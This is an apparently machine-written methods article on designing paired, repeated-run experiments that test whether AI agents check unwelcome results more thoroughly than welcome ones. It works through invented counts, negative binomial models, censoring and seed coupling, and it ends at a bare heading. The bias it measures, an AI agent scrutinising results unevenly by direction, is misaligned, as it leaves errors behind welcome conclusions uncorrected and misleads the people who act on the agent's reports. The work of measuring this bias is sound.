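# Comparing how much AI agents check their work: statistical design for paired, repeated runs

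## What is compared, and why one run of each version is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a file system. Agents analyse data, write software and draft conclusions for people to act on. They also check their work by rerunning an analysis, testing a program, or reopening a file to confirm its contents. If an agent checks unwelcome results more thoroughly than welcome ones, it will tend to catch the mistakes behind unwelcome results and leave in place those behind welcome ones. Its errors will then not cancel out, even if each check is sound.

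Researchers test for this by giving an agent two versions of a task that differ only in which conclusion the result supports, then comparing how much the agent checks its work in each. For example, *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) presented identical medical numbers as data on either alcohol or vaccination and counted the commands that agents ran. Here, a "welcome" result is one the researcher expects the agent to accept readily, and an "unwelcome" result is one the researcher expects it to resist. Neither term describes what the agent feels.

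An agent given the same version twice rarely checks the same number of times. Any difference in checking between the two versions therefore mixes the effect of the result with ordinary variation between runs.

### From transcript to count

A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one version. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a trial and its full record a transcript, consisting of the model's outputs and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes how this record grows. At each step, the model receives a context containing every earlier message and produces a response that may include a tool call. Any tool output is added to the context for the next step.

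Transcripts carry no labels for checks, so the verification count (the number of checking actions in a run) depends on a rule that somebody has to write. Suppose an agent doing a data analysis has just saved its estimate. It then looks up a column in the data dictionary, issues one command that both refits the model and runs the project's test suite, reopens the saved results, and writes that everything looks sound. Different rules could give different counts for these actions.

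The measure in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) includes only calls to recognised project test frameworks, which gives one check, the test suite. The "verify" category in *Verify by Doing* (2026) covers reading an object back after acting on it. This also gives one check, because the reopened results file counts but the dictionary lookup does not. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, accept any step that actively obtains outside evidence on whether a finished solution meets a requirement. Their rule includes the refit, the tests, the reopened file and arguably the lookup, but excludes the closing declaration. They recorded only whether such a step occurred, but the rule could also be used for counting. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026)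 counts each logged action once, however many commands it contains, so the double command counts once. A rule based on commands would count it twice.

None of these rules is wrong, but raw counts from studies with different rules are not comparable, and each study has to apply the same rule to both versions. Applying the rule can also add error. Luo and colleagues had three language models label the transcripts, and on 20 transcripts with human-corrected labels, the models were 77% to 87% accurate. A human or model labeller who can see whether the result was welcome might also count more generously for one version, so it seems wise to hide that where possible.

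Effort measured in tokens depends on which tokens are counted, even though the totals look more objective because software records them. Tokens are the units of text, roughly word fragments, that a model reads and writes. Luo and colleagues report that the smallest model they trained used about 668,000 input tokens and 15,000 generated tokens per successful run before training. After training in verification, generated tokens rose to 61,000 while the total fell from 683,000 to 530,000. Counting only generated tokens would show effort quadrupling, while counting all tokens would show it falling by more than a fifth.

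Both kinds of count measure how much an agent checks, not how well. Luo and colleagues studied ten models working through a command line and found that the agents checked 99.5% of their completed solutions but caught only 61% of the wrong ones. The share caught ranged from 49% to 72% across models, although their rates of checking hardly differed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent reran one test suite 22 times without changing its code, ran out of steps and failed. A higher count in the unwelcome version would show that the agent checked more there, but not that it checked well or that it checked too little in the welcome version.

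### An invented drug trial

The following task and its numbers are invented. An agent receives a data file from a trial of a blood-pressure drug, along with a note that the sponsor expects the drug to work. The agent must report whether it does. In the welcome version, the first standard analysis shows that the drug lowers blood pressure. In the unwelcome version, somebody has swapped the treatment and placebo labels, so the same analysis shows the drug raising blood pressure by the same amount. Everything else is the same, including the columns, missing values, instructions, tools and time limit. The two versions make one pair.

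The sameness matters more than the shared name. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports rejecting one of her own planned comparisons because one arm altered the code repository before handing it to the system while the other used the original. The task label matched but the tasks did not, and subtracting one score from the other would no longer have removed the shared difficulty. In the drug trial, an unwelcome version with a messier data file would draw extra checks for reasons that have nothing to do with the direction of the result. (Even with a perfect swap there is a question of interpretation, since a finding of harm may deserve more scrutiny on its merits. The count cannot settle that.)

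The counting rule for the example is as follows. Once the first estimate has appeared, every tool call that reruns the analysis, runs a test or reopens a file adds one to the verification count, and a call that does several of these still adds one. Checks before that point do not count, because the agent has not yet seen which way the result points. Three runs of each version give these invented counts:

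| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 6 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Unwelcome | 9 | 7 | 17 | 11 |

The within-pair difference, the mean count in the unwelcome version minus the mean count in the welcome version, is 4 checks. But the ranges overlap, with 4 to 11 checks in the welcome runs and 7 to 17 in the unwelcome runs. Run 1 in one row has no connection to run 1 in the other, so a researcher who ran each version once could have seen any of nine combinations. In seven of them, the unwelcome run has more checks, by 1 to 13. In the other two, the welcome run has more, with 11 checks against 9 or 7.

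Such reversals happen with real agents, at least for task scores. In an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 on its first and 0.70 on its third. Qwen would therefore win a comparison of first runs and lose a comparison of third runs. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks and found a lead of 0.054 from single runs, mostly due to one task with a gap of 0.300. With three runs per configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the gap on that task vanished.

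Lowering an agent's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next token, does not eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero and still saw success rates vary, because rounding in the hardware and the way servers batch requests can change which token the model picks. One different token then alters the context for everything after it. Changing the temperature also changes the agent under study. One model in their experiment solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering temperature merely to reduce noise and recommends repeated sampling instead.

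### How sure six runs can make anyone

The mean of a set of counts is their sum divided by their number. The variance measures how far the counts scatter around the mean. It is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of runs. The welcome counts lie 1 below, 4 above and 3 below their mean of 7, so their variance is (1 + 16 + 9)/2 = 13. The unwelcome counts have a variance of 28. The standard deviations are the square roots of these variances, about 3.6 and 5.3 checks, and are easier to picture because they are in the same units as the counts.

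A standard error is the typical distance by which an estimate would move if the researcher repeated the whole experiment with fresh runs. For a mean it is the square root of the variance divided by the number of runs. For the difference between two means from separate runs, the two parts add:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{13}{3} + \frac{28}{3}} \approx 3.7$$

So the estimated difference of 4 checks has a standard error nearly as large as itself.

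A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would cover the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With plenty of data, it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the variances, so the usual correction, which assumes roughly bell-shaped counts and similar scatter in both versions, raises the multiplier to about 2.8. The interval for the drug trial is then about −6 to +14 checks. The data are compatible with much more checking in the unwelcome version, no difference, or somewhat less checking.

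The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the version made no difference. It is commonly misread as the probability that the version makes no difference. If the version made no difference, every way of dividing the six counts into two rows of three would be equally likely. There are 20 ways to do this, and 8 of them produce a gap of 4 or more in either direction, so p = 0.40. The smallest p-value this method can give with three runs per version is 2 in 20, or 0.10, so a single pair of this size could not reach the customary threshold of 0.05 even if every unwelcome run had hundreds of checks.

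Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. Suppose the true difference in the drug trial is 4 checks and the runs scatter as in the table. A t-test, which compares the observed difference with its standard error, would detect an effect in fewer than one study in five. With a standard error of 3.7, the observed difference has to exceed about 10 checks to be significant, so any significant result would be more than twice the size of the true difference. Jarmak notes that experiments with low power generally exaggerate the effects they detect, and recommends calculating power before the study, from a pilot and from the smallest effect that would matter.

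### Three sources of variation

Everything so far concerns one drug trial. A claim about how an agent treats unwelcome results in general needs many pairs, and two further kinds of variation come in with them. For pair number *i*, one can write a count in each version as

$$\text{welcome} = a_i + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{unwelcome} = a_i + d_i + \text{noise}.$$

The term $a_i$ is the amount of checking that the task leads to, whatever the direction of its result. A tidy trial with a clear data dictionary might lead to 7 checks, while a trial with undocumented columns might lead to 30. The term $d_i$ is the true within-pair difference, which may also vary from pair to pair. For example, an agent might add 10 checks when a drug seems to do harm and none when a marketing campaign seems to fail. The variance of $d_i$ across pairs is the effect variance, written τ² (tau squared). The noise is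 whatever makes runs of a single version differ, and its variance is the run-to-run variance.

Subtracting one version's mean from the other's cancels $a_i$, which is the reason for pairing. In Miller's formula for two models answering the same questions, pairing removes more variance when the models' scores are more strongly correlated. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, analysing the differences question by question halves the variance of the comparison without extra runs. (Miller's worked example gives the reduction as a third, but its inputs produce a half.) Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. Scores from one agent on two versions of the same task should be at least as strongly correlated, but this is a guess until someone measures it for verification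 counts.

Pairing does not reduce the other two terms. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise of sampling a model's answer to a given question from the noise of having only some of the possible questions, and the same distinction applies to pairs. Repeated runs average out only the first kind. A thousand runs of each version of the drug trial would determine $d_i$ for that trial almost exactly but provide next to no information about the marketing campaign.

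### Four disputed choices

An analyst has to choose whether to express the effect as a difference or a ratio. In the drug trial, the unwelcome version has 4 more checks, or 1.57 times as many. A pair that goes from 70 checks to 74 has the same difference but a rate ratio of only 1.06. When tasks differ in size, averaging differences and modelling rates can therefore rank the same pairs in a different order.

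With a budget of sixty runs, a researcher can test ten pairs with three runs of each version, or thirty pairs with one run of each. The better choice depends on whether run-to-run variance or effect variance is the larger problem, and the researcher may not know either variance at the start.

Reruns, tests, reopened files and tokens are all evidence of checking, but they can disagree, as the token figures from Luo and colleagues show. Some analysts would combine them into a single scrutiny index, which may be steadier than any one measure. Others would keep them separate, because an index can hide that only one measure changed.

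Finally, an analyst can choose one primary measure before collecting data and test the hypothesis on that measure alone, or can report every defensible measure and show how much the answer depends on the choice. Either approach guards against selective reporting. If six runs of one task can show a gap in either direction, a researcher who looks at several measures and then picks one has a good chance of finding a gap on at least one of them.

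## How much checks and token totals vary between runs of the same task

A researcher planning a study needs to know how much an agent's checking varies between runs of the same task. Most published measurements are of token totals and task scores instead. These differ widely between repeated runs, but estimating the variance of check counts from them requires some assumptions.

### Token totals

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs. Among a model's four runs on the same task, the longest used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, on average. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

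The ratio of the largest total to the smallest is easy to picture, but it grows with the number of runs because each extra run is another chance of an extreme total. If the logarithms of the totals are normally distributed, a twofold ratio among four runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about a third of the mean. Sixteen runs with the same scatter would have a roughly threefold ratio.

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) developed a method for forecasting an agent's token use while it works. To study variation between runs, they had GPT-5.4 repeat 48 tasks under two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Under each harness, it ran the 8 tasks that required searching for answers 16 times each and the other 40 tasks 8 times each. Token use varied widely between runs of the same task on all four benchmarks, which covered software repair, search, knowledge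 questions and long documents. On these tasks, the intervals forecast before a run started were meant to contain 90% of token totals. They averaged about 750,000 tokens wide but contained only 82% of the totals. Some of that width reflects uncertainty about how demanding each task is, so it overstates the variation between runs.

Token totals tend to have a long right tail, with a few runs far above the rest. This is partly because the model rereads the growing context on every call, and the total counts that text each time. Suppose the first call reads 5,000 tokens and each later call reads 1,000 more than the one before. Twenty calls then read 290,000 tokens in total, while forty read 980,000, more than three times as many.

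Token totals are therefore a poor guide to how much the number of checks varies. They also include a lot of work that isn't checking. Bai and colleagues divided some runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into phases, and testing and verification took about 17% of the rounds. However, the more expensive runs of a task had more repeated views and edits of the same files, and reopening a file counts as a check under the rule for the drug trial. So the number of checks probably varies a lot too, but this indirect evidence doesn't show by how much.

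### Scores

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs, but its main analysis of variation is of scores. Agents attempted four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, in 432 configurations per task. The configurations differed in the model, the time allowed, the information provided, the handling of reasoning and the instructions to verify. Each ran five times, for 2,160 runs per task.

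Across the three pooled tasks, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration rather than differences between configurations. That figure covers only runs that made a genuine attempt, defined as beating a trivial answer by a set margin. Including the other completed runs raises it to about 61%.

Repetition accounted for about 67% of the variance in scores among all completed runs of the redshift task, and about 71% on a multiple-choice astronomy test. Neither percentage can be used in a calculation about checks, because both concern scores. A share of variance also depends on how much the configurations differ as well as how much the runs do, so planning a study requires the variance itself. Although the two shares were similar, the typical standard deviation within a configuration was 85% of the gap between a trivial score and the reference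 score on the redshift task, and only 18% on the astronomy test.

Scatter between runs may also shrink as average scores rise but grow as average counts rise. Wiedmann and colleagues found less scatter in configurations with higher scores, perhaps because a good score has little room to improve. Counts have no such ceiling, and Bai and colleagues found more scatter on tasks with higher average token use, although some of that scatter comes from differences between the eight models they pooled. Averages over a whole benchmark can vary less than results on individual tasks. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the overall success rates of two models had standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points over three repeats, but results on individual tasks could still have varied widely.

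### Why checks do not follow a Poisson distribution

The usual starting model for counts is the Poisson distribution. It describes events that happen independently of each other at a constant rate. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

The Poisson distribution has no separate parameter for scatter, and its variance always equals its mean. If an agent averages 8 checks per run, the variance would be 8 and the standard deviation 2.8, and about 97% of its runs would contain between 3 and 14 checks.

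An agent's checks are not independent, because after a failed check the agent changes something and checks again. In one code-repair run that Ouyang and colleagues describe, a failed verification raised the forecast of total token use, which fell again once a workaround passed. Such chains of checks increase the variance between runs. For example, if occasions for checking follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 per run, and each occasion produces exactly two checks, the number of checks has a mean of 8 and a variance of 16, twice the variance of a Poisson count with the same mean.

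The rate of checking also differs from run to run, because runs follow different strategies. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six rather old models on 19 short tasks with simulated tools, repeating each task ten times per model. The ten runs of a task contained 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences on average, depending on the model. When runs diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps, so much of what followed depended on an early choice.

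Suppose half the runs of a task follow a quick strategy with a mean of 4 checks, half follow a thorough one with a mean of 12, and the counts within each strategy are Poisson. The overall mean is again 8. Poisson scatter within the strategies contributes 8 to the variance, the average of 4 and 12. The difference between strategies contributes another 16, because each strategy's mean lies 4 checks from the overall mean. The total variance is 24, three times that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

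Variance larger than the mean is called overdispersion. The negative binomial distribution accommodates it by giving each run its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution (a right-skewed distribution over positive numbers) with mean μ and variance αμ². Given that rate, the count is Poisson. Adding the two sources of scatter gives

$$\text{variance} = \mu + \alpha\mu^2.$$

The number α is the standard deviation of the rates divided by their mean, squared. With the two strategies, the rates have a standard deviation of 4 and a mean of 8, so α = (4/8)² = 0.25. Real runs presumably have a range of rates rather than just two, and the gamma distribution models that range. When α is zero, every run has the same rate and the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

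Using a Poisson model on overdispersed counts produces too many false findings. Suppose both versions of a task have a true mean of 8 checks and a variance of 24. A Poisson model sets the variance equal to the mean, 8, so the standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.7. With enough runs for a bell-curve approximation, the analyst will find a "significant" difference about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

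On some tasks, the variance of the counts may instead be below the mean. In Yagubyan's experiment, agents made 1.9 ± 0.7 tool calls on easy tasks and 3.0 ± 2.4 on hard ones. If the second numbers are standard deviations, as seems likely, the variance on easy tasks was about 0.5, well below the mean. The figures appear to pool several tasks and models, which adds the differences between them to the variance, so runs of a single easy task varied even less on average. On hard tasks the variance was about 5.8, above the mean, but pooling might explain the excess.

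*ARIA* (2026), which used an agent to test car infotainment systems, found a similar pattern in outcomes. It ran each scenario five times. Scenarios that needed one to three navigation steps ended the same way every time, while outcomes varied more in scenarios that needed more than seven. A researcher studying very short tasks may need a model other than the negative binomial, which cannot represent a variance below the mean.

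A brief literature search found no published fit of a count distribution to agents' tool calls or checks. *CheckerBench* (2026) plots tool calls for 300 runs with a smoothed curve, but it has only one run per task, so its spread mixes differences between tasks with differences between runs. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a long right tail in tool calls across training runs and links it to complex tasks, so the tail is little evidence of how repeated runs of one task vary. The negative binomial is a sensible working model because it matches how agents check, but its fit to real verification counts is untested.

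### Runs with no checks, and runs cut off early

Some runs may contain no checks. With a mean of 8 checks per run, a Poisson distribution gives zero checks in about 0.03% of runs, and a negative binomial with α = 0.25 gives zero in about 1.2%. If one run in ten has no checks, the data have excess zeros, or more zeros than either distribution predicts. One plausible cause is that the agent sometimes submits its first answer without checking it, which is a separate decision from how thoroughly to check.

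A hurdle model treats these decisions separately, estimating the probability that a run contains any checks and the number of checks in runs that contain at least one. Wiedmann and colleagues apply the same idea to scores, separating whether a run made a genuine attempt from how well it did. Fitting a single negative binomial to all runs instead gives a larger α. For example, if a tenth of runs contain no checks and the rest follow a negative binomial with a mean of 8 and α = 0.25, the variance across all runs implies an α of about 0.39.

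Runs with no counted checks would be rare under Luo and colleagues' broad counting rule and more common under a rule that counts only recognised test frameworks.

The experimental set-up can also cause zeros. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a counter recorded no tool calls when a model used one interface and 788 when it used another. The number of turns and the time spent in tools confirmed that the count of zero was accurate.

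The same work describes two logging pitfalls. One metric with "tool_calls" in its name holds elapsed seconds, and a counter placed inside the function that runs tests would also have counted the tests used for scoring. It seems wise to read some transcripts before choosing a statistical method for handling zeros.

At the other end of the distribution, limits on turns, tokens, money or time cut runs short. Wiedmann and colleagues allowed 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and 19.3% of their runs ran out of time before submitting an answer. On an RNA-folding task, 72% of configurations finished in some of their five runs but not in others. In *CheckerBench*, 13 of the 300 selected runs ended at the spending limit. *PrimeSeeker* (2026) notes a small cluster of runs near the maximum number of tool calls in one dataset and suggests a tool budget may be responsible.

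The count from a cut-off run is censored, which means it is only a minimum for what the agent would have done with more room. This can hide the effect under study. In the drug trial, the unwelcome runs had 9, 7 and 17 checks. Suppose a turn limit had stopped the last of these after its 12th check. The mean would fall from 11 to about 9.3, and the within-pair difference from 4 to 2.3. The variance would fall from 28 to about 6.3, which is less than the mean, so the counts would no longer look overdispersed. Dropping the unfinished run would reduce the difference further, to 1.

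If agents check more in the unwelcome version, they will also hit the limit more often there, so the bias will not cancel between versions. A high limit avoids most of this bias. Ouyang and colleagues allowed up to 500 model calls, while the median GPT-5.4 run on their software tasks took about 20. If some runs still hit the limit, the researcher can report how many in each version and use a model for censored counts, which treats a count of 12 from a run that hit the limit as "at least 12".

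### Planning values, and how to replace them with estimates

For a larger study built on the drug trial, suppose that an agent averages 8 checks in the welcome version and 10 in the unwelcome version, with α = 0.25 in both. These planning values are invented. They give run-to-run variances of

$$8 + 0.25 \times 8^2 = 24 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 + 0.25 \times 10^2 = 35.$$

A Poisson model would give variances of 8 and 10, and so standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.2 checks rather than 4.9 and 5.9. In the welcome version, only about 80% of runs would contain between 3 and 14 checks, with about 10% below that range and 10% above it.

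An α of 0.25 is deliberately a little pessimistic. The token totals from Bai and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of a third of the mean. If the underlying rate of checking varied as much, α would be about 0.1. But checks are only part of what an agent does, and they can vary proportionally more than the token total. For example, two runs of similar length may divide their time differently between exploring and testing.

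A pilot study can replace the guess. Rearranging the variance formula, with the observed mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $s^2$ of repeated runs of one version, gives

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{s^2 - \bar{x}}{\bar{x}^2}.$$

In the original drug trial, the welcome counts had a mean of 7 and a variance of 13, so the estimate of α is (13 − 7)/49 ≈ 0.12. The unwelcome counts had a mean of 11 and a variance of 28, so the estimate is (28 − 11)/121 ≈ 0.14. The two estimates agree mostly by luck, because three runs are too few to estimate a variance well. Even if the counts were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the welcome variance would run from about 4 to about 510. The lower end is below the Poisson variance of 7, and the upper end implies an α above 10.

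Adding runs reduces the standard error of the estimated α slowly. If the planning values for the welcome version are right, the standard error is roughly 0.59 divided by the square root of the number of runs. With ten runs, it is about 0.19, nearly as large as α itself. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 140 runs of one version, more than most researchers would want to do in a pilot.

Combining data across tasks gives a more precise estimate of α. The analyst calculates $s^2 - \bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}^2$ separately for each version of each pair, adds up each quantity, and divides the first sum by the second. With very few runs per version, subtracting $s^2$ divided by the number of runs from each $\bar{x}^2$ removes a small bias. Ten pairs with three runs of each version would give a standard error of about 0.1 if the means are near 8 and we assume α is the same everywhere. Calculating a single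 variance from all sixty counts would make α look far too large, because that variance would include differences between easy and difficult tasks.

Since even a decent pilot leaves α uncertain, it makes sense to see how much the design depends on it:

| α | Variance at mean 8 | Variance at mean 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 20 | 34.4 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 35 | 59 |
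| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The number of runs needed to estimate one pair's difference with a given precision is proportional to the sum in the last column. A researcher who assumes Poisson counts when α is 0.25 will plan for less than a third of the runs required. If the researcher plans for an α of 0.25 and it is actually 0.5, the study will need about 1.7 times as many runs as planned.

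## The case for averaging differences within pairs

The simplest way to analyze a paired study is to calculate the difference within each pair and average these differences. The result is in checks per run, so readers can understand it without statistical training, and anyone with a spreadsheet can reproduce it.

Averaging differences within pairs also requires no model of how counts are distributed. This is an advantage because nobody has yet established which distribution verification counts follow. The average difference remains unbiased whether the counts have excess zeros, overdispersion or a variance below the mean.

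Miller brought this approach to the evaluation of language models. He recommends comparing two models by the difference between their scores on each question, rather than by their overall averages. In a study of checking, the two versions correspond to the two models, and each pair corresponds to a question.

### One number per pair

Suppose a researcher adds seven more pairs to the drug trial, again with three runs of each version. All the numbers are invented.

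| Pair | Welcome mean | Unwelcome mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Marketing campaign | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| School programme | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| Factory sensors | 16 | 13 | −3 |
| Software speed | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Crop yields | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Customer survey | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Air quality | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| **Average** | **9** | **12** | **3** |

The agent made 3 more checks per run, on average, in the unwelcome versions. To find the standard error, the analyst treats the eight differences, not the 48 individual runs, as the data. The differences have a variance of about 14.9, so the standard error is √(14.9/8) ≈ 1.36. With eight pairs, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is about 2.36 rather than 1.96, so the interval runs from −0.2 to 6.2 checks.

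An analyst who compared the two columns as separate groups would also get a difference of 3, but with a standard error of 2.57, because each column mixes tasks that lead to little checking, such as the software speed test, with tasks that lead to a lot, such as the factory sensors.

### The variance of the average difference

Let $D_i$ be the observed difference between the two versions' means for pair *i*, with *K* runs of each version. The task's own level of checking, $a_i$, cancels in the subtraction, so $D_i$ equals the true difference $d_i$ plus the noise in the two means.

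As in the standard error for the drug trial, averaging *K* runs divides each run-to-run variance by *K*, and the two parts add. If *S* is the sum of the two run-to-run variances, averaged over pairs if they differ, then

$$\text{Var}(D_i) = \tau^2 + \frac{S}{K}.$$

Averaging over *P* independent pairs divides this by *P*:

$$\text{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\tau^2 + S/K}{P}.$$

Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models contains the same expression in different symbols.

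The planning values from the previous section give S = 24 + 35 = 59. Suppose τ² = 9, so that the true differences vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 3 checks around their average of 2. With five runs of each version, S/K is 11.8 and the variance of a single pair's difference is 9 + 11.8 = 20.8. Ten pairs then give a variance of 2.08 for the average difference, and a standard error of 1.44 checks. Adding runs reduces only the S/K part of the variance, while adding pairs reduces both parts.

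The analyst doesn't have to estimate τ² and *S* separately to calculate the standard error. The variance of the observed differences already includes both sources of variation, so it estimates τ² + *S*/K directly. Adding an allowance for noise between runs would count that noise twice.

For the same reason, the spread of the differences is not an estimate of τ². In the drug trial, the two run-to-run variances were 13 and 28, a total of 41. If runs in the other seven pairs varied as much, noise alone would contribute 41/3 ≈ 13.7 to the observed variance of 14.9. Only about 1.2 would be left for τ², so the range from −3 to 9 in the table would be almost entirely noise and would not show that the agent treats different subjects differently.

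*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends this subtraction. Without it, the estimate of the variance between questions on a mathematics test, with five answers to each question, had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't help because each one contributes the same bias.

The same work measured both parts of the variance for many pairs of models and found that noise from sampling the answers usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. On the mathematics test, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the one due to sampling. The planning values have a similar balance, with standard deviations of 3 checks for the true differences and 7.7 for the difference between two single runs. But all the measurements were of whether answers were correct, so they only weakly support using these values for checks.

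### Why 100 runs are not 100 independent observations

Ten pairs with five runs of each version produce 100 counts. Matching run 1 of one version with run 1 of the other, and so on, gives 50 differences. These can't be analysed as independent, because the five differences from each pair share the same $d_i$.

Under the planning values, each of these differences has a variance of 9 + 59 = 68. Dividing by 50 gives 1.36, so the standard error comes out as 1.17 instead of the correct 1.44. If the average effect across all possible pairs were zero, the analyst would find a significant difference about 11% of the time rather than 5%. This rate rises as the analyst adds runs, to about 30% with 20 runs of each version.

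Comparing all the unwelcome runs with all the welcome runs as two independent groups can make the standard error too large or too small. This comparison includes the differences between tasks, which makes the standard error larger, but it also treats repeated runs as new evidence about the average effect, which makes it smaller. If $a_i$ has a variance of 36 between tasks, the calculated standard error is about 1.67 with five runs of each version, which is too large. With 20 runs, it is about 0.84, when the correct figure is 1.09. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way.

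Pairs may also depend on each other. If a researcher builds four pairs from one hospital's data, something odd about that data could affect all four. Miller treats related questions as clusters and calculates the standard error from them. On one reading-comprehension test, this more than tripled the standard error. In a small study, the simplest precaution is to build each pair from different material. Otherwise, the analyst can average the related pairs and treat each group as one observation.

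### What pairing buys

Suppose the researcher had used different tasks for the two versions, such as a drug trial with a welcome result and an unrelated crop study with an unwelcome one. The tasks' own levels of checking would no longer cancel. Each version would add 36 to the variance, if the size of the effect is unrelated to how much checking a task leads to. Instead of 20.8, the variance to divide by the number of tasks per version would be

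$$36 + 36 + 20.8 = 92.8.$$

The unpaired variance is about 4.5 times as large as the paired variance, so the unpaired study needs about 4.5 times as many tasks in each version, and 4.5 times as many runs, for the same precision. Ten pairs would give about the same precision as 45 welcome tasks and 45 different unwelcome ones.

Pairing helps more when repeated runs have averaged out more of the noise. With one run of each version, pairing reduces the variance from 140 to 68, a factor of only 2.1. With unlimited runs, the factor would be 9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares two models on 164 programming problems and reports a standard error of about 6 percentage points without pairing or averaging over runs, 4 points with either one alone, and 1 to 2 points with both.

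Run-to-run noise, which pairing leaves untouched, still accounts for 11.8 of the 20.8 in the planning example.

### Sharing random numbers between versions

One way to attack the remaining noise is to make the two versions share it. The software that runs a model uses random numbers to pick tokens, and the seed determines those numbers. If a researcher starts one welcome run and one unwelcome run from the same seed, their counts might rise and fall together. Let *C* be the covariance between two such counts, a measure of how closely they move together. The variance of a pair's difference then becomes

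$$\text{Var}(D_i) = \tau^2 + \frac{S - 2C}{K}.$$

This is an old simulation technique known as common random numbers. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) tested it in an economic simulation and found that it improves precision when outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated. With no correlation, the result is no more precise than with independent runs.

The correlation is likely to be weak for agents. Buffalo (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, points out that reusing a seed works only if each random number determines the same event in both simulations, and this stops being true once their paths diverge. In the drug trial, the 900th random number might choose the name of a statistical test in one version and a comma in the other. The counting rule weakens the correlation further because it includes only checks made after the first estimate appears, and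 by then the agent has read different results in the two versions.

Buffalo's remedy is to tie each random number to a particular event rather than to its position in the sequence. This suits a simulation with a fixed list of possible events, but it is hard to match the events in one agent's transcript to those in another's.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) adapted the technique to language models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. At each position in the text, the software draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Two models receive the same random numbers, so they pick the same token wherever they assign the same probabilities.

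Coupling leaves each model's own behaviour unchanged, so the expected difference between the scores stays the same, but the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the scores. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, coupling two Llama models of different sizes gave an equally accurate estimate of the difference with 40% fewer samples. Very similar models needed up to 75% fewer. On mathematics and programming problems, coupling still helped with similar models but not with less similar ones, because their scores were uncorrelated.

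An agent study meets some of the conditions for coupling. It uses one model, so the vocabulary is the same, and token probabilities may be nearly identical in the two versions until the result appears. After that, the contexts differ, and one extra token in either transcript shifts every later position. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested coupling on short answers rather than long agent runs. Coupling also requires control over how the model picks tokens, or at least access to the token probabilities, which outside researchers often lack.

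Forking is a more direct alternative. The researcher lets the agent work until just before the first estimate, saves the state, and continues from it once with the welcome result and once with the unwelcome one. The two continuations share everything before the fork, but the sampling noise after it remains. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses this kind of fork to train coding agents, comparing the action an agent took with alternatives from the same point.

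The possible gain from forking depends on how much the early part of a run determines the later checking. In the earlier example, the quick and thorough strategies had means of 4 and 12 checks. If the agent settles on a strategy before the fork and keeps it in both versions, the difference between two runs has a variance of 16 instead of 48. If it chooses its strategy only after seeing the result, forking does not reduce this variance.

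Forking requires an environment that the researcher can save and restore, and nothing before the fork may reveal the direction of the result. Sharing seeds is easier, and trying it does little harm. With either method, the researcher still treats each pair's average difference as one observation, and the spread of these differences will reflect any reduction in noise. But researchers shouldn't plan on a reduction until a pilot has shown one.

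### Too few pairs for the usual formulas

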